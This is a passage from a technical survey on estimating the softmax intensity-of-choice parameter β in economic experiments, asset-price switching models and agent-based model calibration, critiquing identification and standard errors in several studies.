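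Very small and very large estimated errors were more common than softmax implies, and moderate ones were less common. The log odds of choosing one move over another are therefore not proportional to the payoff gap, which affects the meaning of β. Participants also favoured the move at the top of the screen, as if it paid about 3 euros more than it did, but a constant for each move can account for this bias.

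Differences between people can produce this pattern even if each person follows the softmax rule. Suppose half of a group has a β of 0.5 and the other half a β of 5. When the payoff gap is 0.1, the group behaves as if β were 2.7. When the gap is 3, it behaves as if β were 0.77, because nearly all the mistakes come from the less sensitive half. A pooled β estimated from an experiment with small payoff gaps could greatly overstate how reliably the same people choose when the gaps are large.

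In the Vienna experiment, Hoelzemann and colleagues report a softmax β of 7.5 when utility runs from 0 at 8 euros to 1 at 48 euros. They note that this is close to the 6.7 for the safe-and-risky game of Goeree and colleagues, where utility ran from 0 at 10 cents to 1 at 370 cents. Per unit of money, however, β is about ten times lower in the Vienna experiment, where the stakes were higher. Averaged over the range of prizes, it is about 0.19 per euro there and 1.9 per dollar in the other game. This may be because people judge payoffs relative to the range on offer. Part of the gap could also come from the payment method, since the Vienna students were paid for only one of their 200 rounds.

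### Language models as players

Researchers have begun to fit β to games between language models, but the estimate reflects both the model's preferences and its sampling temperature, because raising that temperature makes moves more random, much as lowering β does. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had models play a bluffing game at a sampling temperature of 1 and estimated β between 0.53 and 1.11 for five of them. They disclose that the payoff formula behind these estimates came from an earlier description of the game and included a bonus for bluffing that the actual game did not include. The values therefore measure how closely choices followed an incorrect payoff. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did, and for one model, GPT-4o-mini, that rate rose from 8% to at least 65%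 when the researchers reworded the instructions. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat β as a summary of fit, not a measure of rationality.

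## Estimating the parameter from asset prices

Prices do not record individual choices, so to estimate β from them, an analyst has to assume which forecasting rules traders use, calculate how well each rule has performed, and infer from the next price how many traders followed each rule. Brock and Hommes's switching model provides these steps.

### The switching model, step by step

Boswijk, Hommes and Manzan (2007), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity in Stock Prices*, adapted the model to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders can hold a safe asset that pays interest r or shares that pay a dividend Y. Each trader's demand for shares is the return they expect above r, divided by their risk aversion times the variance they expect. The model sets the net supply of shares at zero, so the price has to make all demands add up to zero. This gives

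P = Σ n(h) E(h)[next price + next dividend] / (1 + r)

where n(h) is the share of traders who use rule h and E(h) is that rule's forecast. The price is therefore the discounted average forecast, and a rule with more users has more influence on it.

All traders agree that dividends grow at an average rate g. If they also had rational expectations about prices, the price would be (1 + g)/(r − g) times the dividend. Boswijk and colleagues put this fundamental ratio at 18.6 before 1951 and 29.6 afterwards. The model tracks x, the actual price-dividend ratio minus the fundamental one.

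Traders know the fundamental ratio but disagree about what will happen to the gap. They don't yet know the current price when they place their orders, so they base their forecasts on the previous gap, x(t−1). Fundamentalists expect the next gap to be φF times as large, with φF below 1. Chartists expect it to be φC times as large, with φC above 1. The pricing equation becomes

R x(t) = [n φF + (1 − n) φC] x(t−1) + shock

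where n is the share of fundamentalists and R = (1 + r)/(1 + g), about 1.03 for recent decades.

The latest profit of a rule with coefficient φ is proportional to

π = [x(t−1) − R x(t−2)] × [φ x(t−3) − R x(t−2)]

The first bracket is the excess return on shares. The second is the excess return that the rule predicted, which determines how many shares its users bought or sold short. They make money if both brackets have the same sign. The softmax rule then gives the share of fundamentalists:

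n = 1 / (1 + exp(β[π(C) − π(F)]))

Boswijk and colleagues leave constant factors out of the profits, so their estimate of β equals the sensitivity to profit times (1 + g)², divided by the product of risk aversion and the variance traders expect. More risk-averse traders take smaller positions and earn smaller profits, which lowers the estimate even if they respond just as strongly to each dollar of profit.

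### One period by hand

Suppose the fundamental ratio is 30 and the actual ratio over the last three years was 40, 40 and 43, so the gaps were 10, 10 and 13. Let φF be 0.8, φC be 1.1 and R be 1.03.

When the gap was 10 for the second time, shares would break even only if it rose to 10.3. Chartists expected 11 and bought, while fundamentalists expected 8 and sold short. The gap rose to 13, which was 2.7 above break-even. Chartists earned 0.7 × 2.7 = 1.89 and fundamentalists earned −2.3 × 2.7 = −6.21, a difference of 8.1.

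If β is 0.2, the share of chartists is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2 × 8.1)), or 83%. The average coefficient is then 1.05, and the new gap before any shock is 1.05 × 13/1.03 = 13.26. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Share of chartists | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.99 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 12.72 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 13.26 |
| 1 | 99.97% | 13.88 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 13.88 |

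Raising β from 1 to 10 changes the predicted gap by about 0.001. Even raising β from 0 to infinity changes it by only 1.9, while the shocks in Boswijk and colleagues' yearly data have a standard deviation of 4.8. A single year of prices therefore provides almost no information about β, and the analyst has to hope that many years together provide more.

### How a higher β can destabilise the price

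With coefficients of 0.8 and 1.1, and R set to 1 for simplicity, the gap grows only if chartists make up more than two thirds of the market. β can affect whether they reach that share.

Suppose traders compare forecast errors instead of profits, and the gap has stayed at x for several periods. Fundamentalists expected 0.8x and were wrong by 0.2x. Chartists expected 1.1x and were wrong by only 0.1x, so they attract more traders. If traders measure relative performance as the difference between the errors divided by their sum, the share of chartists is 1/(1 + exp(−β/3)), which reaches two thirds at β = 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. When β is higher, the gap starts to grow, which makes the chartists' forecasts more accurate and draws in still more traders. This explains the threshold of 2.05 in the simulations by ter Ellen and colleagues.

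Their threshold for absolute performance was 6.95. The difference between the two rules' errors is 0.1x, where x is the gap between the price and the fundamental value, so chartists make up two thirds of traders when β times x equals 6.93. The reported threshold is therefore consistent with a simulation that starts with a gap of 1. With an initial gap of 0.1, the threshold would be about 69, so it depends on the size of the initial disturbance as well as on the two rules. Very close to the fundamental value, both errors are tiny, so traders split almost evenly between the rules and the gap shrinks by about 5% per period at any β.

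The effect of β also depends on how traders measure performance. If they compare profits and R is above 1, a steady positive gap favours fundamentalists, because overpriced shares return less than the safe asset and short sellers gain. Boswijk and colleagues point out that large, steady gaps then push the proportion of fundamentalists towards 100%. A high β can therefore help to close a gap that it would widen if traders compared forecast errors.

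Chiarella, He and Zwinkels (2014), in *Heterogeneous expectations in asset pricing*, fitted a switching model to the S&P 500 and found that it was stable without shocks. With random shocks, it still produced bubbles about as long and as large as the real ones, so bubbles in the data do not show that β is above the threshold at which the model becomes unstable.

### Least squares on the S&P 500

The analyst can estimate the model by nonlinear least squares. For any trial values of φF, φC and β, past gaps determine each rule's profits, the profits determine the shares, and the shares determine the predicted next gap. A computer program adjusts the three values until the sum of squared prediction errors stops falling. The analyst does not need to simulate traders, because every quantity in the formula comes from observed prices and dividends.

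Boswijk and colleagues estimated the parameter from yearly data up to 2003, calculating the fundamental value first from dividends and then from earnings. *Booms, busts and behavioural heterogeneity in stock prices* (Hommes and in 't Veld, 2017) used quarterly data up to 2016. In its model, traders judge each rule by a weighted average of the rule's past profits, in which each quarter counts about 0.82 times as much as the one after it.

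The table compares each switching model with a linear model, in which the gap shrinks by the same percentage every period. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. AIC values are comparable only within a row.

| Data and fundamental value | φF | φC | β | Standard error of β | AIC, switching | AIC, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
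| Yearly, dividends | 0.762 | 1.135 | 10.29 | 6.94 | 3.18 | 3.24 |
| Yearly, earnings | 0.80 | 1.097 | 7.54 | 4.93 | 2.17 | 2.24 |
| Quarterly, constant risk premium | 0.948 | 1.018 | 3.171 | 9.412 | 2.802 | 2.800 |
| Quarterly, varying risk premium | 0.765 | 1.016 | 5.042 | 8.572 | 2.480 | 2.530 |

None of the four estimates of β differs significantly from zero by the usual test. The estimates also cannot be compared with each other, because gaps in the price-earnings ratio and the price-dividend ratio are measured in different units, and the quarterly model averages profits over time.

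The yearly data favour the switching model over the linear one. *Behavioral heterogeneity in stock prices*, the published version of the article, also rejects the linear model using a bootstrap test. The usual critical values do not apply here, so the bootstrap generates artificial data to find how large the test statistic can become by chance.

In the quarterly data, whether switching improves the fit depends on which model is used for the fundamental value. With a constant risk premium (the extra return investors require for holding shares), the models with and without switching fit almost equally well. The last row uses a model by John Campbell and John Cochrane, in which investors require a higher premium when their consumption falls close to its habitual level. Switching then clearly improves the fit. However, Hommes and in 't Veld had to add a large, permanent jump in 1995 to make this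 fundamental value follow share prices. The jump raises the share of the variation in the price-dividend ratio that the fundamental value explains from 3% to 75%. This evidence for switching therefore depends on an adjustment that Campbell and Cochrane's theory does not explain.

Hommes and in 't Veld also fixed β at 1 and at 10 and re-estimated the other parameters. The table shows the results for the constant risk premium. The last column is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily than the AIC.

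| Model | φF | φC | Residual variance | R² | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 1 | 0.938 | 1.023 | 14.34 | 0.939 | 2.801 | 2.868 |
| β estimated (3.171) | 0.948 | 1.018 | 14.26 | 0.939 | 2.802 | 2.882 |
| β fixed at 10 | 0.944 | 1.024 | 14.15 | 0.940 | 2.792 | 2.872 |
| Linear | 0.973 for everyone | | 14.24 | 0.938 | 2.800 | 2.840 |

The fit hardly changes between β = 1 and β = 10, but the residual variance is slightly lower when β is fixed at 10 than when it is estimated, at 3.171. The true least-squares solution would fit at least as well as any fixed value, so the reported estimate is probably a local minimum, where small changes in the parameters make the fit worse but a distant value would make it better.

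### Why a real effect looks insignificant

Hommes and in 't Veld used simulations to check whether their test could detect switching. They generated artificial prices from their model with β = 1, estimated all the parameters from these prices, and tested whether β was zero. Then they did the same with prices from the linear model.

| Test | Prices from switching model, 268 quarters | Prices from linear model, 268 quarters | Prices from switching model, 5,000 quarters |
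|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects β = 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69% |
| Rejects φF = φC | 48.9% | 4.1% | 100% |

With 268 quarters, the test never detected switching in 10,000 samples, although every sample contained it. With 5,000 quarters, or 1,250 years, it still missed switching in 31% of the samples. The test also gives an insignificant β when prices come from the linear model, so an insignificant β in the real data is not evidence for or against switching.

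Prices reveal little about β, partly because noise hides its effect when the gap is small and the shares of traders using each rule saturate when the gap is large. In the model with β = 1, moving all traders from the fundamentalist to the chartist rule raises the next predicted gap by about 8% of the current one. If the current gap is 5, this is 0.4 points, compared with a typical quarterly shock of 3.8. At the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, the gap was about 60, so the same move would have added about 5 points. But large gaps also produce large differences in profit. With a gap of 50 and an excess return of 2 points per quarter, chartists earn 8.5 more than fundamentalists. If this continues for a few years, nearly everyone becomes a chartist even at β = 1, so a higher β would barely change the shares.

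β is also hard to estimate because it affects prices only through the difference between the rules. If the coefficients φF and φC are equal, prices do not depend on who uses which rule, so every β gives the same prices. When Hommes and in 't Veld removed the memory of past profits from their quarterly model, they estimated both coefficients at 0.981, so the data contained no information about β.

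The reverse problem arises when β is zero, because the two coefficients, φF and φC, then cannot be estimated separately. Half the traders use each rule, so the price depends only on the sum of the coefficients. Values of 0.938 and 1.023, for example, give exactly the same prices as 0.5 and 1.461. The usual critical values are therefore not valid for a test of β = 0. Boswijk and colleagues, like Hommes and in 't Veld, follow the econometrician Timo Teräsvirta and rely on the difference between φF and φC instead.

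The standard error of β is also misleading. It measures how quickly the fit worsens as β moves away from its estimate. When β is high, raising it further hardly affects the fit, so the standard error becomes very large and strong switching can look insignificant. It is more informative to fix β at each of a range of values, re-estimate everything else, and report all the values that fit almost as well as the best one. The published fits at β = 1 and β = 10 allow a rough version of this. The test statistic for the difference is 268 × ln(14.34/14.15), or 3.6, which is just below the conventional 5% threshold of 3.8. The quarterly data therefore barely distinguish two values that differ by a factor of ten, and do not indicate an upper limit for β.

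### Fixing β instead of estimating it

Hommes and in 't Veld conclude that the analyst can set β to 1. They argue that the exact value is unimportant because the fit and the other coefficients hardly depend on it, and that the evidence for switching comes from the difference between the two rules. Their simulations give this argument some support. With β fixed at 1, the test on the real data rejects the hypothesis that the two rules are equal. The same rejection occurs in 49% of the simulated samples with switching and in 4% of those without it, so it is about 12 times as likely under the switching model as under the linear model.

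However, the linear model has almost the same AIC as the switching model with β = 1 (2.800 against 2.801) and a clearly lower BIC (2.840 against 2.868). The switching model with β = 10 has a better AIC than the linear model but a worse BIC. Hommes and in 't Veld also report an F-test in favour of switching, with a statistic of 4.15 and a threshold of 3.84. That threshold is for one extra parameter, but the switching model has two, one for the second rule and one for the memory of past profits.

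The ratio of 12 to 1 also compares only two explanations. It suggests that the pull towards the fundamental value varies over time, which the linear model rules out. Changes in monetary policy or in the kinds of people who own shares could cause such variation without anyone choosing a rule by its past profits.

A better argument for the switching model is that its longer-term predictions are very different from the linear model's. Hommes and in 't Veld started both models in the third quarter of 1997, when the price-dividend ratio was near 60. The switching model gives a 5% chance that the ratio exceeds 96 five years later, while the linear model predicts a slow return to the fundamental value. The actual ratio reached almost 90 in 2000. But they estimated the coefficients on the whole period up to 2016, which includes the bubble and the crash, so this was not a test on unseen data.

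Setting β to 1 also assumes a particular sensitivity, because the meaning of β depends on the units. Hommes and in 't Veld divide prices by yearly dividends, which gives a fundamental ratio of 30.6. With quarterly dividends, the ratio would be 122.5. All gaps would be four times as large and all profits 16 times as large, so β = 1 would describe traders who are 16 times as sensitive.

Fixing β is reasonable if the analyst wants to estimate the forecasting rules and checks that the estimates stay the same at other values of β, as they do here at β = 10. But because the value of 1 was assumed rather than estimated, it is not evidence that investors have a β of 1, and anyone who uses it in another model is making the same assumption.

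### Estimates from eight markets

Ter Ellen and colleagues fitted their model of relative performance to eight markets, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2015 where available. They took the average price over the last five years as the fundamental value and measured the gap between price and fundamental value in logarithms. In their 2017 working paper, the general formula for the share of traders using each rule has the wrong sign and would send traders to the less accurate rule, though the formula for two groups is correct in sign.

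The standard errors below come from the t-statistics reported in the paper. The fourth column gives the share of traders who would use the better rule if it forecast perfectly. The last column shows how much switching raises the log-likelihood compared with fixed, equal shares. Switching adds two parameters, so it improves the AIC only if the gain is above 2.

| Market | β | Standard error | Highest share for the better rule | Gain in log-likelihood |
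|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.142 | 0.44 | 54% | 0.1 |
| Dollar-pound | 1.034 | 0.47 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Nasdaq (mostly technology shares) | 1.117 | 0.98 | 75% | 2.0 |
| Consumer prices | 1.300 | 0.21 | 79% | 25.6 |
| House prices | 2.125 | 0.19 | 89% | 78.7 |
| Oil | 2.730 | 3.25 | 94% | 2.6 |
| Gold | 19.074 | 23.8 | 100% | 10.4 |
| Dollar-yen | 30.949 | 71.8 | 100% | 1.8 |

Ter Ellen and colleagues conclude that traders switch more readily in financial markets than in the markets for houses and consumer goods. They suggest this is because houses are costly to trade and hard to sell short. But the conclusion rests mainly on the estimates for gold and the yen, which are smaller than their standard errors. Only three estimates are more than twice their standard error, and the highest of these is for houses.

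The paper's robustness checks support the same conclusion. The next table shows how β changes when the model includes the interest rate on safe assets, when it uses a fundamental value based on dividends, rents or purchasing power, and when the data are monthly.

| Market | Main estimate | With interest rate | Other fundamental value | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.142 | 0.000 | 52,954 | 1.276 |
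| Dollar-pound | 1.034 | 1.140 | 42.26 | 3.093 |
| Nasdaq | 1.117 | 1.148 | 0.267 | 0.163 |
| Consumer prices | 1.300 | 1.224 | | 2.269 |
| House prices | 2.125 | 1.913 | 1.802 | |
| Oil | 2.730 | 2.857 | | 1.787 |
| Gold | 19.074 | 1.046 | | 9.009 |
| Dollar-yen | 30.949 | 0.489 | 33.68 | 777.9 |

Adding a small interest rate to the model lowers the estimated β from 31 to 0.5 for the yen and from 19 to 1 for gold. The prices are the same, so a change in behaviour cannot explain the drop. Ter Ellen and colleagues suspect an identification problem. For the S&P 500, the estimates of β range from 0 to 52,954, and in the main version the test does not reject the hypothesis that the rules are equal (p = 0.60). If they are equal, any value of β fits the data equally well.

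Very high estimates can also appear when the true β is low. For each of several true values between 0 and 2, Ter Ellen and colleagues simulated 220 quarters of prices 1,000 times and estimated β from each simulation. In the version of the model with relative errors, a few extreme results brought the average estimate for some true values close to 100. In the version with absolute errors, the averages were around 1,000. After the researchers removed the 10% of estimates furthest from zero, the averages in the relative version were close to the true values. An analyst studying a single market has only one estimate and can't tell whether it belongs to the extreme 10%. Values such as 19 or 31 are therefore weak evidence that β is above 2.

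House prices give the most consistent results, with estimates near 2 in every column, but two other results in the same paper are reasons for caution. When traders judge the rules by their errors over the last four quarters instead of one, the estimate is −2.4 (t-statistic −6.8), which would mean that people move to the *less* accurate rule. With eight quarters, it is 3.1.

The large gain in log-likelihood for houses may also have a simpler cause. House prices rise or fall for many quarters in a row, and the main model has no term for the latest price change. Ter Ellen and colleagues estimated another version in which chartists extrapolate that change. Even with fixed shares, its log-likelihood is 742, compared with 631 for the main model with switching. The two versions explain slightly different quantities, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to ignore. Switching still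 improves the fit of the version with price changes, with a β of 1.7, but it adds only 9 to the log-likelihood. Most of the original gain therefore probably came from momentum in house prices.

### A recent calibration without switching

*Revisiting the Excess Volatility Puzzle Through the Lens of the Chiarella Model* (Kurth, Majewski and Bouchaud, 2025) fits a model of fundamentalists, trend followers and noise traders to monthly prices of share indices, bonds, commodities and currencies, some going back to about 1800. Traders in the model do not choose between rules, and each group's influence is constant, so there is no softmax rule and no intensity of choice, β, to estimate.

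Their equations do contain a β, but it measures the weight of trend followers in the market. Without shocks, the price settles at its fundamental value if

κ > α(βγ − 1)

where κ is the strength of the fundamentalists, α is the rate at which trend followers forget old returns, and γ is how sharply they react to a trend. With κ = 0.01, α = 1/7 and γ = 2, the price begins to cycle once β exceeds 0.535. A higher β destabilises prices here too, but because trend followers trade more, not because anyone has become more sensitive to performance. These values therefore cannot serve as estimates of the inverse temperature.

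Kurth and colleagues removed the softmax rule but still found an identification problem, because their data only weakly constrain some combinations of the remaining parameters.

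## Calibrating the parameter by simulation

Least squares worked for the switching models in the previous section because an analyst could calculate each rule's past profits from published prices. This is not possible in some other models. In 2012, Franke and Westerhoff proposed a family of models in which fundamentalists and chartists both place partly random orders. In one version, traders move towards the group that has earned more. Each group's earnings depend on its own orders, but an analyst can observe only the combined effect of all orders on the price. To calculate the probability of the next price, the analyst would have to average over every possible split of past orders between the groups. It is much easier to simulate the model with random orders and compare the results with the data.

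### Matching simulated moments

A moment is a summary statistic of a series, such as the variance of returns or the correlation between the sizes of successive returns. The simulated method of moments looks for parameter values that give simulated series the same moments as the data:

1. Choose the moments and calculate them from the data.
2. Pick trial values of the parameters, simulate many series, and average each moment over them.
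3. Calculate the distance J = h′Wh, where h lists the gaps between real and simulated moments and W is a matrix of weights.
4. Repeat with other trial values and keep the ones with the smallest J.

If the moments were uncorrelated, J would be the sum of the squared gaps, each divided by the variance of its moment. A gap therefore counts for less if its moment varies a lot by chance. The analyst needs at least as many moments as free parameters, and some of the moments have to change when β does.

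Zila and Kukacka (2023), in *Moment set selection for the SMM using simple machine learning*, show how much the estimates depend on the choice of moments. They simulated 6,750 days of returns from a Franke-Westerhoff model with known parameters and tried to recover seven of those parameters. For each trial value they averaged the moments over 100 simulated series, and they allowed up to 4,000 trials per estimate, for a total of up to 2.7 billion simulated days. To weight the moments, they built 5,000 new series from blocks of 250 or 750 days of the original series and measured how much the moments varied across them.

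With the nine moments that Franke and Westerhoff had chosen for this model, the typical error was 57% of a parameter's true value. Zila and Kukacka started from 22 candidate moments and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal left the smallest error. The best set had 11 moments and an error of 36%, while a set of seven had an error of 37%. Measuring these errors requires the true parameters, so an analyst with real data has to choose the moments using simulations at guessed values. Zila and Kukacka estimated seven parameters but fixed β at 1.

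### A redundant scale in the Franke-Westerhoff model

They had to fix something, because the model contains one parameter too many. In the version they used, the attractiveness of the fundamentalist strategy is

a = α₀ + αₙ(n(F) − n(C)) + αₚ(p − p*)²

where α₀ is a general leaning, αₙ measures herding towards the larger group, and αₚ measures the pull of mispricing, the gap between the log price p and its fundamental value p*. The share of fundamentalists in the next period is 1/(1 + exp(−βa)). Since β multiplies all three coefficients and appears nowhere else, doubling β and halving the coefficients leaves every simulated price unchanged. The rows below all describe the same market.

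| β | α₀ | αₙ | αₚ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.327 | 1.79 | 18.43 |
| 2 | −0.164 | 0.895 | 9.22 |
| 18.43 | −0.018 | 0.097 | 1 |

The first row contains the values that Zila and Kukacka used. We could not distinguish these rows even with more data, better moments or a faster computer. With β fixed at 1, each coefficient is in units of log odds, and a mispricing of 0.2 raises the log odds of being a fundamentalist by 18.43 × 0.04, or 0.74. The last row fixes αₚ instead, so β is measured per unit of squared log mispricing.

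### Searching with a cheap substitute for the model

When each simulation takes minutes or hours, thousands of trials take too long. The analyst can then train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the distance J, or another measure of misfit, from the parameter values. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine Learning—Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, put such a surrogate inside two standard search methods, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation. Both methods keep a population of trial values and use the better ones to generate new candidates. The program ranks the candidates by the surrogate's predictions, runs the real model only for the top half, and updates the surrogate with the results before the next round. The real runs are essential because a search that relies only on the surrogate can settle on parameter values that look good only because the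 surrogate's prediction is wrong.

Besides the search range and the number of simulations, the analyst must choose a search method, a type of surrogate and a measure of misfit. Habtemariam and Lee tested 48 combinations, including searches without a surrogate. On the Brock-Hommes model, the best combination with a surrogate had a 20% lower parameter error than the best search without one and took 32% less time. Every surrogate saved time, but not all of them improved accuracy. The two simplest surrogates significantly reduced accuracy when combined with the genetic algorithm, and no other difference in accuracy was significant.

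The choice of misfit measure had the largest effect on the quality of the fit. An earlier surrogate study by Lamperti and colleagues compared the distribution of simulated returns with the real one. This measure ignores the order of the returns, although switching between rules depends on what happens from one period to the next. A surrogate also cannot make up for data that contain little information about β. If the misfit hardly changes with β, small errors in the surrogate's predictions can determine which values the search keeps. An error averaged over all parameters can hide this problem, so readers can judge how accurately a study estimates β only if it reports the error for β separately.

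### Simulated maximum likelihood

The analyst can avoid choosing moments by using simulations to approximate the likelihood itself. Kukacka and Barunik (2017), in *Estimation of financial agent-based models with simulated maximum likelihood*, applied this method, which Kristensen and Shin developed, to the Brock-Hommes model:

1. Pick trial values for β and the other parameters.
2. For each date, start from the actual prices up to the day before, draw N random shocks, and calculate the N next prices that the model would produce.
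3. Place a narrow bell curve, called a kernel, on each simulated price and average the heights of these curves at the price that actually occurred. This average estimates the probability density of the observed price.
4. Add up the logarithms of these densities over all dates, and search for the parameters that make the sum largest.

The program uses the same random draws for every trial value, so that the likelihood changes smoothly. The analyst must choose N, the search range, the distribution of the shocks and the kernel width. A common rule sets the width at (4/(3N))^(1/5) times the standard deviation of the simulated prices. With N = 500, the width is 31% of the standard deviation, and the smoothing makes normally distributed prices look about 5% more spread out than they are.

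The method also requires that past data determine every input to the model's next step, as they do in the Brock-Hommes model. With normal shocks, the next price in that model is normally distributed around its predicted value, so the likelihood can be calculated exactly without the kernel. Any difficulty in estimating β there comes from the data or the model, and a better approximation would not remove it.

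### Testing whether the method recovers β

Kukacka and Barunik first applied the method to simulated data. Their market had one fundamentalist rule and four other rules with randomly drawn trend and bias coefficients. They ran each test 1,000 times, using 5,000 periods and N = 1,000. The table shows the results for a true β of 1 when β is the only unknown.

| Conditions | Median estimate | Middle 95% of estimates |
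|---|---|---|
| Shocks with standard deviation 1 | 0.99 | 0.69 to 1.33 |
| Shocks with standard deviation 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.86 |
| As above, but with more similar rules | 1.00 | −1.00 to 3.00 |
| Analyst assumes shocks ten times too large | 0.98 | −1.00 to 3.00 |
| Successive shocks have a correlation of −0.1 | 0.04 | −1.00 to 0.75 |
| Successive shocks have a correlation of +0.1 | 2.14 | 1.30 to 3.00 |

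The medians in the first four rows don't show whether the method works. Kukacka and Barunik searched between −β and 3β, a range centred on the true value, so random guesses would also have had a median of 1. Only the spread of the estimates shows whether the method works, and it is narrow only in the first row. In the third and fourth rows, the estimates fill the whole range, so the data provide almost no information about β.

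The last two rows are more worrying for real data. The model assumes that successive shocks are uncorrelated, but a correlation of just 0.1 moved the typical estimate from 1 to nearly 0 or above 2. Because β was the only free parameter, any pattern in the shocks affected its estimate. The bias was much smaller when the shocks were ten times as large.

Kukacka and Barunik also estimated β together with the coefficients of a single chartist rule. When the true β was 0.5, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with only 0.04 for the trend coefficient, whose true value was 0.4. The likelihood changed very little with β, the same weakness that Hommes and in 't Veld found with least squares.

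### Six stock indices

They then fitted the model with one chartist rule to about 20 years of daily prices for six stock indices, ending in 2013. They estimated β, the trend coefficient g, the chartists' bias and the size of the shocks. They used a moving average of prices over 61 or 241 days, centred on the current day, as the fundamental value. This average includes future prices, and the price returns to it by construction.

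The table shows the results for the 61-day average. Fundamentalists expect a gap of zero between price and fundamental value, and chartists expect g times the last gap. The last column is twice the correlation between the gaps on successive days.

| Index | β | Standard deviation of β | g | Twice the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| Nasdaq | 0.002 | 0.146 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
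| DAX | 0.001 | 0.112 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| FTSE | 0.000 | 0.113 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| Hang Seng | −0.004 | 0.150 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| Nikkei 225 | 0.008 | 0.100 | 1.60 | 1.78 |

The switching coefficient β is statistically insignificant for every index, while the estimated trend-following coefficient g is many times its standard deviation. Kukacka and Barunik conclude that trend following is clearly present but that they cannot detect systematic switching. The standard deviations come from 1,000 runs on the same data with different random draws and starting points, so they don't include the uncertainty from having only one price history.

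The significant estimate of g is weak evidence for two groups of traders. At β = 0, each group makes up half the market, so the model predicts that the next gap will be about g/2 times the last one. The estimate of g is therefore roughly twice the correlation between successive gaps, as the table shows. This means that a price above its moving average today is usually still above it tomorrow, which a model with one type of trader could reproduce equally well.

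Kukacka and Barunik acknowledge that the model loses much of its meaning without switching, but they also estimate a version with fixed shares and report that fundamentalists make up about 56% of the market. The data cannot show which group is larger, however, because in that version the share of chartists and their coefficients affect the price only through their products. For the S&P 500, 43% chartists with g = 1.96 and 50% chartists with g = 1.69 imply the same prices.

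The estimates of β near zero are also hard to interpret because of their units. The paper's summary statistics give the gaps in index points, with a standard deviation of 26.5 for the S&P 500 and 562 for the Hang Seng. If the estimation used the gaps in this form, β is measured per squared index point. Suppose the S&P 500 rises by 10 points relative to its moving average, after a gap of 20 points two days earlier. The chartist rule then earns 10 × 1.57 × 20, or 314, more than the fundamentalist rule. At β = 0.015, 99% of traders would use the chartist rule. A standard deviation of 0.12 would therefore cover the range from no switching to almost complete switching.

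The reported log-likelihoods for the S&P 500 are also puzzling. They are −1.49 with switching and −4.02 with fixed shares, although the two versions would be almost the same model if β were really zero. Either the two figures are on different scales, or the switching term affects the fit more than its small coefficient suggests.

### A macroeconomic model

In *Estimation of heuristic switching in behavioral macroeconomic models*, Kukacka and Sacht (2023) extended simulated likelihood to several series at once. Their model explains American inflation, the central bank's interest rate and the output gap (the difference between output and its trend). People in the model forecast inflation and output with one of three rules: adjust their previous forecast towards the latest value, extrapolate the latest change, or combine that change with a long-run average. Each rule's payoff is the negative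 of its latest squared forecast error. Kukacka and Sacht estimated β, which they call γ, together with seven other parameters.

Using 260 quarters from 1954 to 2019, they found a β of 1.40, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 7.26. If people choose between a rule that has just missed by half a percentage point and one that has just missed by a full point, a β of 1.40 implies that 74% choose the more accurate one. The ends of the interval imply 59% and 99.6%. This interval again describes repeated runs, here 300, on one data set.

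In their simulation tests with a true β of 1 and 250 quarters of data, the median estimate was 0.98, but the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.08 to 2.98. With 5,000 quarters, they ran from 0.83 to 1.21. An economist with the usual amount of macroeconomic data can therefore learn the rough size of β at best, even if the model is exactly right.

There are signs that it is not. The estimated effect of interest rates on output is zero, and so is the coefficient on the latest change in the extrapolating rule. Kukacka and Sacht suggest that the model may be misspecified. When they set the interest-rate effect and the slope linking inflation to output at values from earlier studies, β stayed between 1.39 and 1.49. They also had to fix the size of the shocks in advance, which is a concern because a wrong shock size hurt the estimates so much in the stock-market tests.

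Kukacka and Sacht estimate β at 0.76 for the years up to 1987 and 3.39 afterwards, and suggest that people were less willing or able to learn from their mistakes when inflation was volatile. With about 130 quarters in each period, chance could explain much of the difference. The scale of the payoffs, which depend on squared forecast errors, could also explain much of it. If typical forecast errors were 2.1 times as large in the earlier period, squared errors were about 4.5 times as large, and the two values of β would describe equally strong switching.

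In most of the similar models that Kukacka and Sacht list, the researchers chose β rather than estimating it. De Grauwe's early models use 1, Hommes and colleagues use 0.4, and De Grauwe and Ji use 2. Among the exceptions, Özden estimated 2.1 and Fischer 78.6.

### Bayesian inference with neural networks

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which says how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, and wants the posterior, which says the same after seeing them. Neural posterior estimation learns this step from simulations:

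1. Draw many sets of parameters from the prior and simulate a series from each.
2. Train a neural network to take a series as input and return a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced it.
3. Give the network the real series. The distribution it returns is the approximate posterior.
4. If this is too imprecise, draw new parameters from the approximate posterior, simulate again, and continue the training with a correction for the uneven sampling.

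The analyst chooses the prior, the number of simulations and rounds, and the network design. The method rules out any parameter value outside the prior's range.

Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, trained a network on 10,000 simulations and then adapted it to a changed model with 2,500 more. One of their test models was a Brock-Hommes market with four rules, for which they could compare the network's estimates with the exact likelihood. Most versions of the method broadly recovered the true posterior.

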